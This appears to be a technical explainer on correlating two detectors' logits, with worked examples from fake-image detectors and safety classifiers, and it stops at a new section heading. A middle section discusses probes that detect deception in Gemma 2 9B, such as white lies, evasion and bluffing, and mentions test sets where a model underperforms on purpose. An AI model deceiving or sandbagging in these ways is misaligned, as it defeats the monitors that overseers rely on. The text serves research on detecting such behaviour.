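# Correlating the logits of two detectors as a measure of how similarly they decide

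## What does it mean to correlate two detectors' logits?

The correlation of two detectors' logits is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely their raw scores follow each other on the same inputs. A detector here is any model that gives each input a score for one yes-or-no question, such as whether an image is fake or, for a safety classifier, whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Probes are detectors that take a language model's internal activations as input, for example to detect whether the model is lying.

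People who have two detectors for the same question usually want to know how different they are. The second adds little besides running costs if it responds to the same things in the input as the first, but it may catch what the first misses if it responds to different things. Correlating their scores is an easy way to get some evidence about this, since it requires only both detectors' scores on the same inputs and no access to either model's weights or training data.

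### From image to logit to verdict

Fake images make a convenient running case. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, trained five detectors to separate AI-generated pictures from human artwork. Each starts from a large image network that had already learned general visual features elsewhere. The researchers left that network unchanged and used it to turn every picture into a list of numbers, between 512 and 2,048 of them depending on the network. On top they trained a single linear layer, which reduces the list x to one number:

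z = w · x + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in the list, and b is a constant. The result z is the logit, the detector's raw score. It can take any value. A positive logit leans towards "AI-generated" and a negative one towards "human". The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. Inverting the formula gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so the logit is the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, start by treating the logit of a detector trained with the usual objective as the log odds that the image is fake, given the mix of images in the training data. Strictly, this holds only for a calibrated detector, one whose probabilities match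 the frequencies (about 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 are fake). Many detectors are not calibrated, and the logits of each are then scores on its own scale.

A detector flags an image when its score is above a chosen threshold. The default is a probability of 0.5, which is a logit of 0. Thakur and colleagues chose their thresholds using a validation set of 15,000 labelled pictures, which they kept out of training and used only for tuning. They tried 99 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 and each time kept the one with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of AI pictures caught and the share of human pictures correctly passed. The five thresholds were between 0.50 and 0.58. A validation set is also the natural place to correlate two detectors, because neither was trained on it and its labels are available if needed.

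Correlating logits rather than probabilities preserves differences that the sigmoid compresses near 0 and 1. For example, logits of 4 and 8 become probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, which look nearly the same, although the odds are about 55 to 1 and about 3,000 to 1. This compression matters more the better the detector is. When Thakur and colleagues plotted the probabilities from their two strongest detectors, most human pictures sat near 0 and most AI pictures near 1. A correlation of such probabilities mostly reflects which end each picture is near. Logits also keep the differences between pictures at the same end, which one would hope to use when asking whether two good detectors work in the same way.

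### Pearson's r on six inputs

The usual correlation is Pearson's r. For each input, take the distance of detector A's logit from A's average, do the same for B, and multiply the two distances. The product is positive when both logits lie on the same side of their averages and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Add up the products, then divide by a term that measures how widely each detector's logits spread, so that the result always falls between −1 and 1. With aᵢ and bᵢ for the two logits on input i, and ā and b̄ for the averages:

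r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

An r of 1 means that all the points (aᵢ, bᵢ) lie exactly on a rising straight line, and an r of −1 means that they all lie exactly on a falling one. An r of 0 means that the two detectors' logits have no linear relationship.

Suppose two detectors score six images, three real and three fake. The last column of the table is for later.

| Image | True class | A's logit | B's logit | Product | 2 × B + 5 |
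|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | real | −3 | −2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | real | −2 | −3 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | real | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | fake | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | fake | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | fake | 3 | 3 | 9 | 11 |

Both averages are 0, so the logits are already distances from the average. The products of the paired logits add up to 26. The squares of A's logits add up to 28, and so do the squares of B's, so the denominator is √(28 × 28) = 28 and r = 26/28, or about 0.93.

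At a threshold of 0, both detectors classify all six images correctly. Their logits correlate at r = 0.93 rather than 1 because the detectors order the images differently within each class. A gives image 1 the lowest logit, while B gives it to image 2, and they also rank images 4 and 5 in opposite orders. Applying the sigmoid to the logits before correlating them raises r to 0.97, even though the detectors haven't changed. Much of the 0.93 comes from the gap between real and fake images, which any two competent detectors will share.

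### What r ignores

Now replace B's logits with the last column of the table, where each is doubled and then raised by 5. The average moves from 0 to 5, so the distances from the average are just twice what they were. The products now sum to 52 and the denominator becomes √(28 × 112) = 56. The answer is 52/56, which is 0.93 again. This holds in general. Adding a constant to all of a detector's logits, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves r exactly where it was. (A negative multiplier flips its sign.)

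Ignoring such shifts and stretches is mostly convenient when comparing detectors, because they often come from the training recipe and have little to do with what the detector picks up on. Thakur and colleagues had twice as many AI pictures as human ones in their training set, and weighted the human ones more heavily to compensate. Without those weights, an ideally fitted detector would give logits higher by ln 2, about 0.69, on every picture. It would be odd to call that a different way of detecting fakes. *Black Boxes, White Noise* (Farmahinifarahani and Lopes, 2023) makes the same point with two functions, one of which always outputs double the other. The functions do something very similar, and a correlation shows this while a test for equal outputs would not.

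Detectors in use do differ this much in scale. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, ran five fake-image detectors, three of them versions of one architecture, on 2,000 pictures of faces. The best threshold in hindsight was 0.059 for one detector and 0.881 for another, or about −2.8 and 2.0 as logits. Such an offset does not change Pearson's r.

But r also doesn't measure whether two detectors make the same decisions. Take a detector whose logits are A's plus 5, so that the six images get 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. Its correlation with A is exactly 1, but at a threshold of 0, A is right on every image and the other detector calls all six fake. Yang and colleagues effectively did this with existing detectors. They subtracted a single constant from the logits, which they chose using about 100 images from the data they wanted to test on. On a test set with fakes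 from GLIDE, a text-to-image generator, this raised the detector RINE's accuracy at the default threshold from 53% to 97%. The old and new logits differ only by a constant, so their correlation on that test set is 1 despite the difference in accuracy.

So a high r is not enough to conclude that two detectors will agree once their thresholds are fixed. This limitation is acceptable for someone who will tune each threshold anyway, but probably not for someone comparing two products as shipped.

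The invariance covers only changes that apply to every input alike. In the failures that Yang and colleagues describe, the logits of fakes from an unfamiliar generator all shift towards the "real" side by roughly the same amount, while those of real images stay roughly where they were. If that happens to one detector and not the other, r over a mixture of generators will generally change. Curved distortions of the scale also change r, as the sigmoid example showed. Rank correlations use only the order of the scores, so distortions that preserve the order don't affect them. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes ended up preferring a rank correlation.

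### Detectors with two outputs

Many detectors produce two logits per input, one for "real" and one for "fake", and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function. For two classes this gives

p(fake) = e^(z_fake) / (e^(z_fake) + e^(z_real)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_fake − z_real)))

which is the sigmoid of the difference. The difference z_fake − z_real is therefore the single logit to correlate. Using z_fake alone would be a mistake: raising both outputs by the same amount leaves the probability untouched, so either output on its own contains an arbitrary part that can vary from input to input.

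The sign of the correlation depends on the order of each detector's outputs, so that order should be checked first. One of the detectors that Singh and colleagues used lists "artificial" first and "human" second, the reverse of the others in their system, and code that assumed the common order silently inverted its scores. This error would turn an r of 0.93 into −0.93. A large negative correlation between two detectors that both perform well is more likely to come from a labelling bug than from a real difference in how they decide.

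### Similar outputs and similar insides

Correlating logits compares the outputs of two models. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such comparisons by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), calls this functional similarity and distinguishes it from representational similarity, which compares the models' internal activations on the same inputs. Representational similarity is harder to measure. Two of the detectors that Thakur and colleagues built describe a picture with 512 and 2,048 numbers, in no common order, so anyone comparing them must first decide which rearrangements of those numbers count as the same description. Comparing logits doesn't require this decision, because a high score means "fake" in both models.

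Two models can produce similar outputs from quite dissimilar activations. If their outputs differ, however, Klabunde and colleagues reason that their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that when a certain distance between two models' logits is small, their internal representations are approximately linear transformations of each other. But the theorem applies to that distance, not to Pearson's r, and it would be unwise to rely on it for detectors. A detector's one logit is a single weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of features, and two detectors can produce similar sums from almost entirely different features.

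### Two inferences from a high r

One inference people draw from highly correlated logits is that the detectors decide alike. In a weak sense this is nearly true by definition, and Farmahinifarahani and Lopes do define two functions as similar when the correlation of their outputs exceeds some threshold. In a stronger and more useful sense, deciding alike means relying on shared cues, which are properties of the input that move both logits. Logits can be correlated without shared cues. In the face pictures that Singh and colleagues used, the real images they checked all had one JPEG compression setting and the AI-generated images all had another. One detector could score those pictures by their compression and a second by traces of the generator, and their logits would still rise and fall together because both cues track the label. *When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar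 Features* (2021) states more generally that two networks that do fairly well at the same classification task will have correlated logits.

The other inference is that the detectors fail alike, so that both will miss the same fakes and an image altered to fool one will fool the other. The reverse inference, that detectors with less correlated scores make up for each other's failures, guides choices in practice. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a research programme that built detectors for hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, defines the distance between two detectors as one minus a rank correlation of their outputs, and uses these distances to propose small groups of detectors to combine. In *Robust Deepfake Detection*, Le-Phan, Le and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.906 to 0.921 between the predictions of the three parts of their deepfake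 detector. They took these values as a sign of "complementary decision boundaries" because they are below 1, while acknowledging that the shared labels raise them. Another reader could take 0.92 as a sign that the parts are nearly redundant, and the correlation alone cannot show which reading is right.

One difficulty is that failures are rare. The best detector in the study by Thakur and colleagues made fewer than 100 errors on 30,000 test pictures from the generators it had trained on. A correlation over all 30,000 is computed almost entirely from pictures that this detector gets right, whereas the claim that two detectors fail alike is about the few it gets wrong.

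## Why might correlated logits show that two detectors decide alike?

The argument for the measure is that when two detectors rely on the same cues, their logits rise and fall on the same inputs, which gives a high r. How strongly a high r suggests shared cues depends on what else could produce the correlation.

### Shared cues, private cues and noise

Write each logit as a sum of three parts:

logit of A = α × C + P_A + N_A

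logit of B = β × C + P_B + N_B

Here C is the strength of a shared cue, say unnaturally smooth skin in a portrait, and α and β are the weights that the two detectors give it. P_A stands for A's private cues, which affect A's logit but not B's, and P_B stands for B's private cues. The last terms are noise. A trained detector normally gives the same picture the same logit every time, so noise here means the part of its response that would change if someone retrained it from a different random start.

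Suppose that the private cues and the noise are unrelated to C and to each other. Then only C makes the two logits vary together, and if α and β are both positive,

r = √(share of A's variance due to C × share of B's variance due to C)

If the shared cue accounts for 80% of the variance in A's logits and 45% of the variance in B's, r is √0.36 = 0.6. For r to reach 0.9, the product of the two shares must be 0.81, so each share must be at least 81%. This minimum also holds for several shared cues taken together. A cue that raises one logit and lowers the other reduces r. Under these assumptions, a high r is strong evidence that the detectors rely on the same cues.

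Real networks seem to learn a mixture of common and private features. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one image classifier from different random starts, and the copies' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They then correlated the activations of single units in two of the copies over a validation set. In the first layer, the best-matched units correlated at nearly 1 and the worst-matched at about 0.3, so some features had a close counterpart in the other network and others apparently had none. These correlations are between internal units rather than detectors' logits, but they make the three-part model look reasonable.

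The assumption most likely to fail is that one detector's private cues are unrelated to the other's. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, studied the same problem in human experts. In their model, each expert forms a weighted sum of the cues, plus random error. They found that correlations among the cues usually affect the experts' agreement more than the similarity of their weights does. For example, suppose there are eight cues, each pair correlates at 0.5, and one expert weights them in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on to 8 while another reverses those weights. Under their formula, without random error, the two experts' opinions correlate at 0.94, because each sum consists mostly of what the cues have in common.

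Broomell and Budescu also tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who estimated the value of unnamed players from a few statistics. Two of the four groups received four statistics each. In one, the statistics correlated at 0.49 on average and the experts' estimates correlated at 0.77, compared with the model's prediction of 0.85. In the other, the statistics correlated at 0.74 and the estimates at 0.88, compared with a prediction of 0.92. The predictions were roughly right, though the groups were tiny.

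Cues for fakeness are also correlated with each other, because they all correlate with the label. Two detectors can therefore rely on quite different cues and still have highly correlated logits.

### What graded scores add to verdicts

Comparing verdicts, for example by counting how often both detectors flag the same input, gives little evidence of shared cues when both detectors are accurate. They make few errors, and on all other inputs their verdicts agree because both are right.

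Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 10 of 1,000 real photographs. If their errors are unrelated, they should share 0.1 false alarms on average. If their logits on real photographs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, they should share about 0.5. Finding no shared false alarms would therefore be weak evidence for either case, whereas the 1,000 pairs of logits are enough to distinguish them because they give the correlation to within about 0.06.

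The logits also show which correctly classified inputs come closest to the threshold. If both detectors give heavily retouched portraits their highest scores among real photographs, retouching, or something that goes with it, probably moves both logits. This pattern would be visible even if both detectors classified every portrait correctly.

### The formula for two linear detectors

For linear detectors, r follows directly from the weights and the data. Take two probes whose logits are w_A·x + b_A and w_B·x + b_B, where x is the same list of activations for both. Let S be the covariance matrix of x over the inputs, a table that records how much each number in the list varies and how each pair varies together. The variance of A's logits is then w_A'S w_A, where the prime turns a column of weights into a row. The covariance of the two probes' logits is w_A'S w_B. Substituting these into the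 definition of Pearson's r, which ignores the constants b_A and b_B, gives

r = w_A'S w_B / √(w_A'S w_A × w_B'S w_B)

The formula weights each direction by how much the data vary along it. If the numbers in x are uncorrelated, each one adds A's weight times B's weight times its variance to the numerator. A direction along which the inputs hardly differ therefore contributes almost nothing, even if both probes give it large weights.

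For example, if A has weights (1, 3) and B has weights (1, −3), the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors is −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite judging by their weights alone. But if the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, r is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. If both numbers varied equally, r would be −0.8. So r describes two detectors on a particular set of inputs, and it can change a great deal on a different set.

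The formula also covers the earlier case of one detector that uses only compression and another that uses only generator traces. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so r is the correlation between the two cues. It would be close to 1 on pictures where the cues always occur together and close to 0 on pictures where they are unrelated.

For linear probes on language models, r captures how a probe behaves on given data much better than the plain cosine does. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to recognise various kinds of truth and lying in Llama 3.3 70B. Each activation vector has 8,192 numbers, but the data effectively vary along fewer than 100 directions. They compared a probe trained on one dataset with a probe trained on the dataset they wanted to test it on, using the formula above with S computed from the test data. This measure,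 which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98% of the variation in how well the first probe did on the new dataset, while the plain cosine explained 56%. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended this to three models and 24 datasets. The formula explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while the plain cosine explained as little as 6%.

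### Sixteen deception probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, went further and used correlated scores to infer what different probes have in common inside a model. To train each probe, they gave Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google, simple factual statements as if these were its own responses, along with an instruction either to be honest or to be dishonest in a particular way. The probe learned to tell from the activations at layer 20 which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

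Sixteen pairs of instructions covered types of deception such as white lies, evasion and bluffing, and seven control pairs covered non-deceptive behaviour such as joking or role-playing. All 23 probes used the same set of about 200 facts, so they differed only in the instructions. The researchers ran every probe on the model's responses in ten deception datasets and computed Pearson's r for each pair of probes over all the responses together. A clustering algorithm then sorted the probes into five groups.

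| Cluster | Probes | r within the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| 2 | bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure dishonesty | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| 3 | backstab, hoax, pretense | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| 4 | counterfeit | – |
| 5 | the seven controls | 0.47 to 0.84 |

Natarajan and colleagues concluded that the probes in the first cluster share a direction in the model's activations. They suggested that the 16 instructions are different ways of reaching a smaller number of "deceptive intent" directions, and that the counterfeit probe seems to be distinct. The controls formed a separate cluster, which they took as a sign that the directions are meaningful.

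The first part of this seems right. The probes are linear and take the same activations, so an r of 0.9 means that their weights largely agree along the directions in which these responses vary. The probes were also too inaccurate to correlate this strongly merely because both track deception. Accuracy is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A generic deception probe averaged 0.689 over the ten datasets. Even choosing the best deception-type probe for each dataset afterwards gave only 0.797.

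It is less clear that the shared directions represent deceptive intent. The ten datasets differ in more than honesty. They include role-play, questions about world knowledge and tests on which the model underperforms on purpose. Any direction that separates one dataset from another would raise r between all the probes that respond to it. The controls' correlations with one another also overlap with those in the second and third clusters, so an r of 0.6 or 0.7 in this experiment can arise without deception. And if the clusters correspond to kinds of intent, the counterfeit and forgery probes should probably be in the same one, because the instruction to make up fake sources or evidence is very close to the instruction to fabricate details or evidence. Yet one of them stands alone and the other belongs to the tightest cluster.

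In a separate experiment, Natarajan and colleagues tested whether each probe works best on its own type of deception. They built 16 synthetic test sets, one for each type, in which half of the responses were deceptive in that way. The matching probe would have no advantage if all the probes had learned the same direction, and would nearly always come first if each had learned its own. It was among the top three in 8 of the 16 sets, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe in 12.

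Many probes did well on the evasion, hoax and forgery sets, and the researchers infer that the probes probably capture some common signal. This supports the idea of a shared component, but it is weaker evidence for the particular clusters, since hoax is in a different cluster from evasion and forgery. The counterfeit probe did far better than the generic one on the counterfeit test set, which fits its position as an outlier.

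The differences between probes were also fairly stable. The deception-type probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On one dataset, where the model lies about facts it knows, the generic probe had an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while the probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. A single r over all ten datasets can hide such differences.

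### Good detectors correlate whatever their method

The main objection to the measure, which applies to detectors better than these probes, is that good detectors will have nearly equal logits however they compute them. Each input has a true log odds that the answer is yes, given what the input contains, and good detectors all estimate it closely. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one agree for the same reason, although they work quite differently.

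In the three-part model, the true log odds take the place of the shared cue. Write A's logit as L + e_A and B's as L + e_B, where L is the true log odds and the e terms are the detectors' errors. If L has a standard deviation of 4 over the validation set, and the errors are unrelated with a standard deviation of 1, r is 16/17, or 0.94. Halving the errors raises r to 0.98. In this model, better detectors have more highly correlated logits regardless of how either one works.

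For linear probes there is an exact version of this. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte prove that, with equally many positive and negative inputs, the correlation between any probe and the best possible linear probe depends only on how well each of them separates the two classes. If the best probe separates them very well, the correlation is approximately

r = s / √(4 + s²)

where s is the distance between the first probe's average scores for the two classes, in units of the standard deviation within a class. An s of 4 gives 0.89. Any other probe with an s of 4 also gives 0.89, whatever its weights are. This explains why r predicted performance so well in their experiments, but it also means that r with the best probe says nothing about mechanism beyond what the performance already shows.

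Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on all their kinds of truth together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each distinguished true from false with high accuracy in every domain. The plain cosine between the weights of any two of these probes is zero, but their scores must still correlate because both follow the truth.

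*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two neural networks can both be arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have dissimilar internal representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a model only has to preserve the information relevant to its task, so two models may discard different parts of the rest. The theorem in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* doesn't apply here, because it requires more possible answers than the representation has numbers, and a yes-or-no question has only two.

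A more detailed question would therefore be a stronger test of whether two models decide alike. If they agree on which of twenty generators made each picture, or that none did, they must also agree on which pictures are fake, but they could agree on which are fake and still disagree on the generators.

The objection is stronger when the detectors are better. It has little force against the deception probes, which were far from the true log odds. It also assumes that both detectors have the same information. If one examines a picture's pixels and the other only the data stored with the file, the true log odds given each input can differ, and two excellent detectors might correlate only moderately. For two good detectors with the same inputs, however, I expect a high r almost regardless of method. A high r then shows that they behave alike on data like the validation set, which may be all that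 someone replacing one detector with a cheaper one needs. Controlling for the labels removes only part of the problem, because the true log odds also vary among the fakes and the real images.

### What would show a shared mechanism

Two probes on the same activations can also be compared by their weights. If the comparison accounts for how the data vary, it gives the logit correlation r again. The plain cosine between the weights adds information because it includes directions along which the validation inputs hardly vary but other inputs, including deliberate attacks, might. Detectors built on different networks have no common list of features, so their weights cannot be compared.

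Large weights can also be a poor guide to what affects a model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, at the same layer as the deception probes. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of features, with only a few active at a time. They ranked its 16,384 features by how closely they align with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's own answer of "true" or "false" responds to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common.

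When the researchers then removed 16 features that ranked high on both lists, the model's answer changed for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. Choosing features by both their activity and their alignment with the probe worked much better than choosing by alignment alone (18% against 6%). So even if several deception probes share a direction, the model may make little use of it when it deceives, and finding out requires an intervention like this one.

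When the likely cues can be measured, statistics can narrow things down before anyone intervenes. Psychologists who study human judgement use a formula called the lens model equation, which *Determinants of linear judgment* sets out for the correlation between a person's judgements and the true values. The same algebra works for two detectors. Predict each detector's logits from a list of measured cues, such as compression, sharpness and brightness, using linear regression. Then

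r = G × R_A × R_B + C_res × √((1 − R_A²)(1 − R_B²))

R_A and R_B measure how well the cues predict each detector's logits, G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and C_res is the correlation between what the predictions leave unexplained. With R_A = 0.9, R_B = 0.8, G = 0.95 and C_res = 0.3, the correlation r between the detectors' logits is 0.76, of which the measured cues contribute 0.68. This shows only that the logits correlate with those cues, so a detector that uses generator traces will still appear to use compression if traces and compression are correlated in the data.

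Changing one cue at a time can show whether two detectors share it. For example, one could save the same pictures at several compression settings and measure how far each detector's logit moves, in units of that detector's usual spread. If both logits move in the same direction by similar amounts, compression is a shared cue. If only one moves, the other detector doesn't rely on compression, even if the logits had a correlation of r = 0.95 on the original pictures. Stronger compression can also damage the generator's traces, so the test should include real photographs, which have no such traces. Each test covers only the cue that was changed, so the detectors may still share others.

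## How much of the correlation comes from the labels and from easy inputs?

Two accurate detectors will almost always have positively correlated logits on a validation set with similar numbers of fake and real images. Each gives most fakes a high logit and most real images a low one, so if one detector's logit is high, the image is probably fake and the other's logit is probably high too. This would happen even if the detectors had nothing else in common, so the correlation isn't much evidence of how they work until the label's contribution is removed.

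### Splitting the covariance by class

The covariance of two detectors' logits, which is the average of the products in Pearson's r, splits exactly into two parts:

covariance = average covariance within the classes + covariance of the class averages

The within-class part uses each logit's difference from its class average, and the between-class part uses the class average in place of each logit. The variance of each detector's logits splits in the same way.

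In the earlier example with six images, the products of the paired logits add up to 26. Both detectors average −2 on the real images and 2 on the fakes, so the class averages contribute 6 × 4 = 24, and differences between images of the same class contribute only 2. The squares of each detector's logits add up to 28, with 24 again from the class averages and 4 from differences within the classes. The correlation within each class is therefore 2/4 = 0.5, although the pooled correlation is 26/28 ≈ 0.93. If the detectors' logits were uncorrelated within each class, the pooled correlation would still be 24/28 ≈ 0.86.

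Saccenti (2023), in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, warns biologists about the same effect. In one simulation, two unrelated quantities each averaged 40 in one group of 100 observations and 43 in another, with a standard deviation of 1. They correlated at 0.01 and 0.08 within the groups and at 0.76 over all 200 observations. In real data, two genes correlated at 0.1 and −0.1 in two separate conditions and at 0.66 in both together. Saccenti explains that the problem is worst when researchers first select genes whose activity differs between the conditions, because the group averages of such genes are far apart. Training a detector also pushes the averages of the two classes apart, by design.

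### The correlation that class separation produces

A short formula gives the size of the effect. Since r ignores shifts and stretches, express each detector's logits in units of their spread within a class, so that the within-class variance is 1. Let d be the distance between the two class averages, the same for both detectors, and let p be the share of positives. The average of the positives lies (1 − p)d above the overall average and that of the negatives lies pd below it. The class averages therefore add

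s = p(1 − p)d²

to the variance of each detector's logits, and the same amount to their covariance. If c is the within-class correlation, the total covariance is c + s and each total variance is 1 + s, which gives

r = (c + s) / (1 + s)

The table shows what this means for detectors of different quality. The AUC values (the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative) are calculated for logits that are normally distributed within each class.

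| Share of positives | d | AUC | r if c = 0 | r if c = 0.5 | r if c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.998 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.998 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

On a balanced set, two excellent detectors have a pooled correlation r of 0.80 even if their logits are unrelated within each class. If they ranked the images within each class in exactly opposite orders, so that c = −1, r would still be 0.6. How similarly they treat images of the same class can therefore only move r between 0.6 and 1.

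Rearranging the formula recovers the within-class correlation from the pooled one:

c = r − s(1 − r)

At d = 4 on a balanced set, a pooled r of 0.95 implies c = 0.75 and a pooled r of 0.90 implies c = 0.5. Inferring c from r multiplies any error in r by 1 + s, which is 5 here. The inferred c also depends heavily on d. For example, Le-Phan and colleagues report correlations of 0.906 to 0.921 between the parts of their deepfake detector. If those parts' predictions behaved like logits on a balanced set, the correlations would imply a c of about 0.7 at d = 3, but only 0.3 to 0.4 at d = 5. Computing c directly from the labelled logits is much better than inferring it from r and d.

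The pooled correlation depends as much on the share of positives as on the quality of the detectors. Suppose two safety classifiers with d = 4 have unrelated logits within each class. Their pooled correlation is 0.80 on a test set that is half harmful replies, but about 0.14 on ordinary traffic that is 1% harmful. Pooled correlations from validation sets with different shares of positives are therefore not comparable. When only 1% of replies are harmful, r mostly describes the negatives, but people running a safety classifier probably worry more about the harmful replies.

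When the two detectors separate the classes by different amounts, d_A and d_B, the label contributes p(1 − p) × d_A × d_B to the covariance. If c is 0, the pooled correlation is A's correlation with the label multiplied by B's. For example, a detector with d = 4 correlates with a balanced label at 0.89 and one with d = 2 at 0.71, so the two correlate with each other at 0.63.

The formula also assumes that c is the same for positives and negatives. If c is 0.9 among the real images and 0.1 among the fakes, a balanced set gives the same pooled r as if c were 0.5 in both classes, so the two within-class correlations are worth reporting separately.

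Groups other than the labels can also raise the correlation. Fakes from several generators form groups within the positive class, and so do the ten datasets over which Natarajan and colleagues correlated their deception probes. If two detectors both give one generator's pictures higher logits than another's, the correlation among the fakes rises. Groups can also lower the correlation. Saccenti shows a simulated case in which two quantities correlate at 0.72 within each of two groups but at only 0.20 overall. This could happen with detectors if one gave a new generator's pictures unusually low logits and the other gave them unusually high logits.

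### Decision variable correlation

Vision scientists use a measure called decision variable correlation, which removes the label's contribution. It comes from signal detection theory, which describes an observer who must decide, for example, whether a noisy picture contains a faint target. The theory assumes that the observer reduces each picture to a single number, the decision variable, and answers yes if it exceeds a criterion. A detector's logit is a decision variable, and its threshold is a criterion.

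Sebastian and Geisler (2018), in *Decision-variable correlation*, extended the theory to two observers of the same pictures, who can be two people, a person and a model, or one person on two occasions. Six numbers describe the pair: each observer's separation between the classes (the d above), each observer's criterion, and the correlation between their decision variables within each of the two classes. The label is constant within a class, so it cannot contribute to these correlations. The observers' criteria don't affect them either, but they do affect measures based on verdicts, such as Cohen's kappa.

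Sebastian and Geisler had people detect a blurry spot of light in visual noise and found higher correlations when the spot was present than when it was absent, which is another reason to compute the correlation separately for each class. They also found that people's correlations were about equal to the square root of their efficiency, a measure of performance relative to an ideal observer. A person who computed the ideal observer's decision variable with some noise added would have this correlation with the ideal observer. So the within-class correlation can also depend on how well an observer performs.

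A few lines of code can correlate two detectors' logits, separately among the positives and among the negatives. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared image networks with monkeys' brains, which provide no logits, so they had to estimate the decision variables. They used 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories, such as cars, chairs and faces, and made the estimates as follows.

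1. For each picture, take the observer's internal activity. For each of two macaques, this was the activity of 100 neurons in V4 and IT, two visual areas of the brain, averaged over 50 showings. For a network, it was the activations of the layer just before the final one.
2. Reduce this activity to 25 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activity varies most. With thousands of numbers and only 800 pictures for a pair of categories, many directions separate the categories about equally well, and two identical networks could seem different because the analysis happened to choose different ones.
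3. For a pair of categories, say cars and chairs, find the weighted sum of the 25 numbers that best separates them. Its value for a picture is the decision variable.
4. Correlate the two observers' decision variables among the cars and, separately, among the chairs. Do this for every pair of categories and average the results.

Recordings from neurons are noisy, and noise lowers correlations. To correct for this, the researchers split each observer's neurons or network units into two random halves and obtained a decision variable from each half. The correlation between an observer's own halves estimates its reliability. The corrected correlation is

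corrected correlation = correlation between observers / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where the numerator averages over the four ways of pairing a half of A with a half of B. For example, if the halves of A correlate at 0.5, those of B at 0.8, and A's halves with B's at 0.3, the corrected value is 0.3/√0.4, or 0.47.

The two monkeys correlated with each other at 0.57, and pairs of ordinary networks were about as similar to each other. On average, 43 networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled photographs, correlated with the monkeys at 0.29, and the more accurate networks correlated with them less. Nine networks trained to resist deliberately altered images correlated with the monkeys no more strongly (0.27), although they correlated with each other at 0.69. Networks trained on larger datasets correlated with the monkeys at 0.24.

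A pooled correlation would have hidden much of this. A linear classifier trained on the monkeys' neurons was about 93% correct. Two observers that each had that accuracy on a balanced set would have a pooled r of 0.78 if their within-class correlation were 0.29, and 0.86 if it were 0.57. The networks also separated the categories well but had only modest within-class correlations with the monkeys, which is some evidence that good classifiers need not treat individual images alike.

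The method makes some strong assumptions. The monkeys were only looking at the pictures, so the decision variable, which is the best weighted sum of their neurons' activity, may not be anything the animals used. Nonlinear classifiers gave much lower correlations between the monkeys than the linear sums did, which Qian and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The noise correction assumes that the noise in the two halves is unrelated and equally large, and it can produce values above 1 when the halves agree poorly. The main comparison uses only two animals, though the negative trend with accuracy reappeared in a monkey from another dataset.

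Comparing detectors avoids most of these problems because a detector bases its decision on its logit. The result is still hard to interpret, though.

### Why hard inputs correlate unrelated detectors

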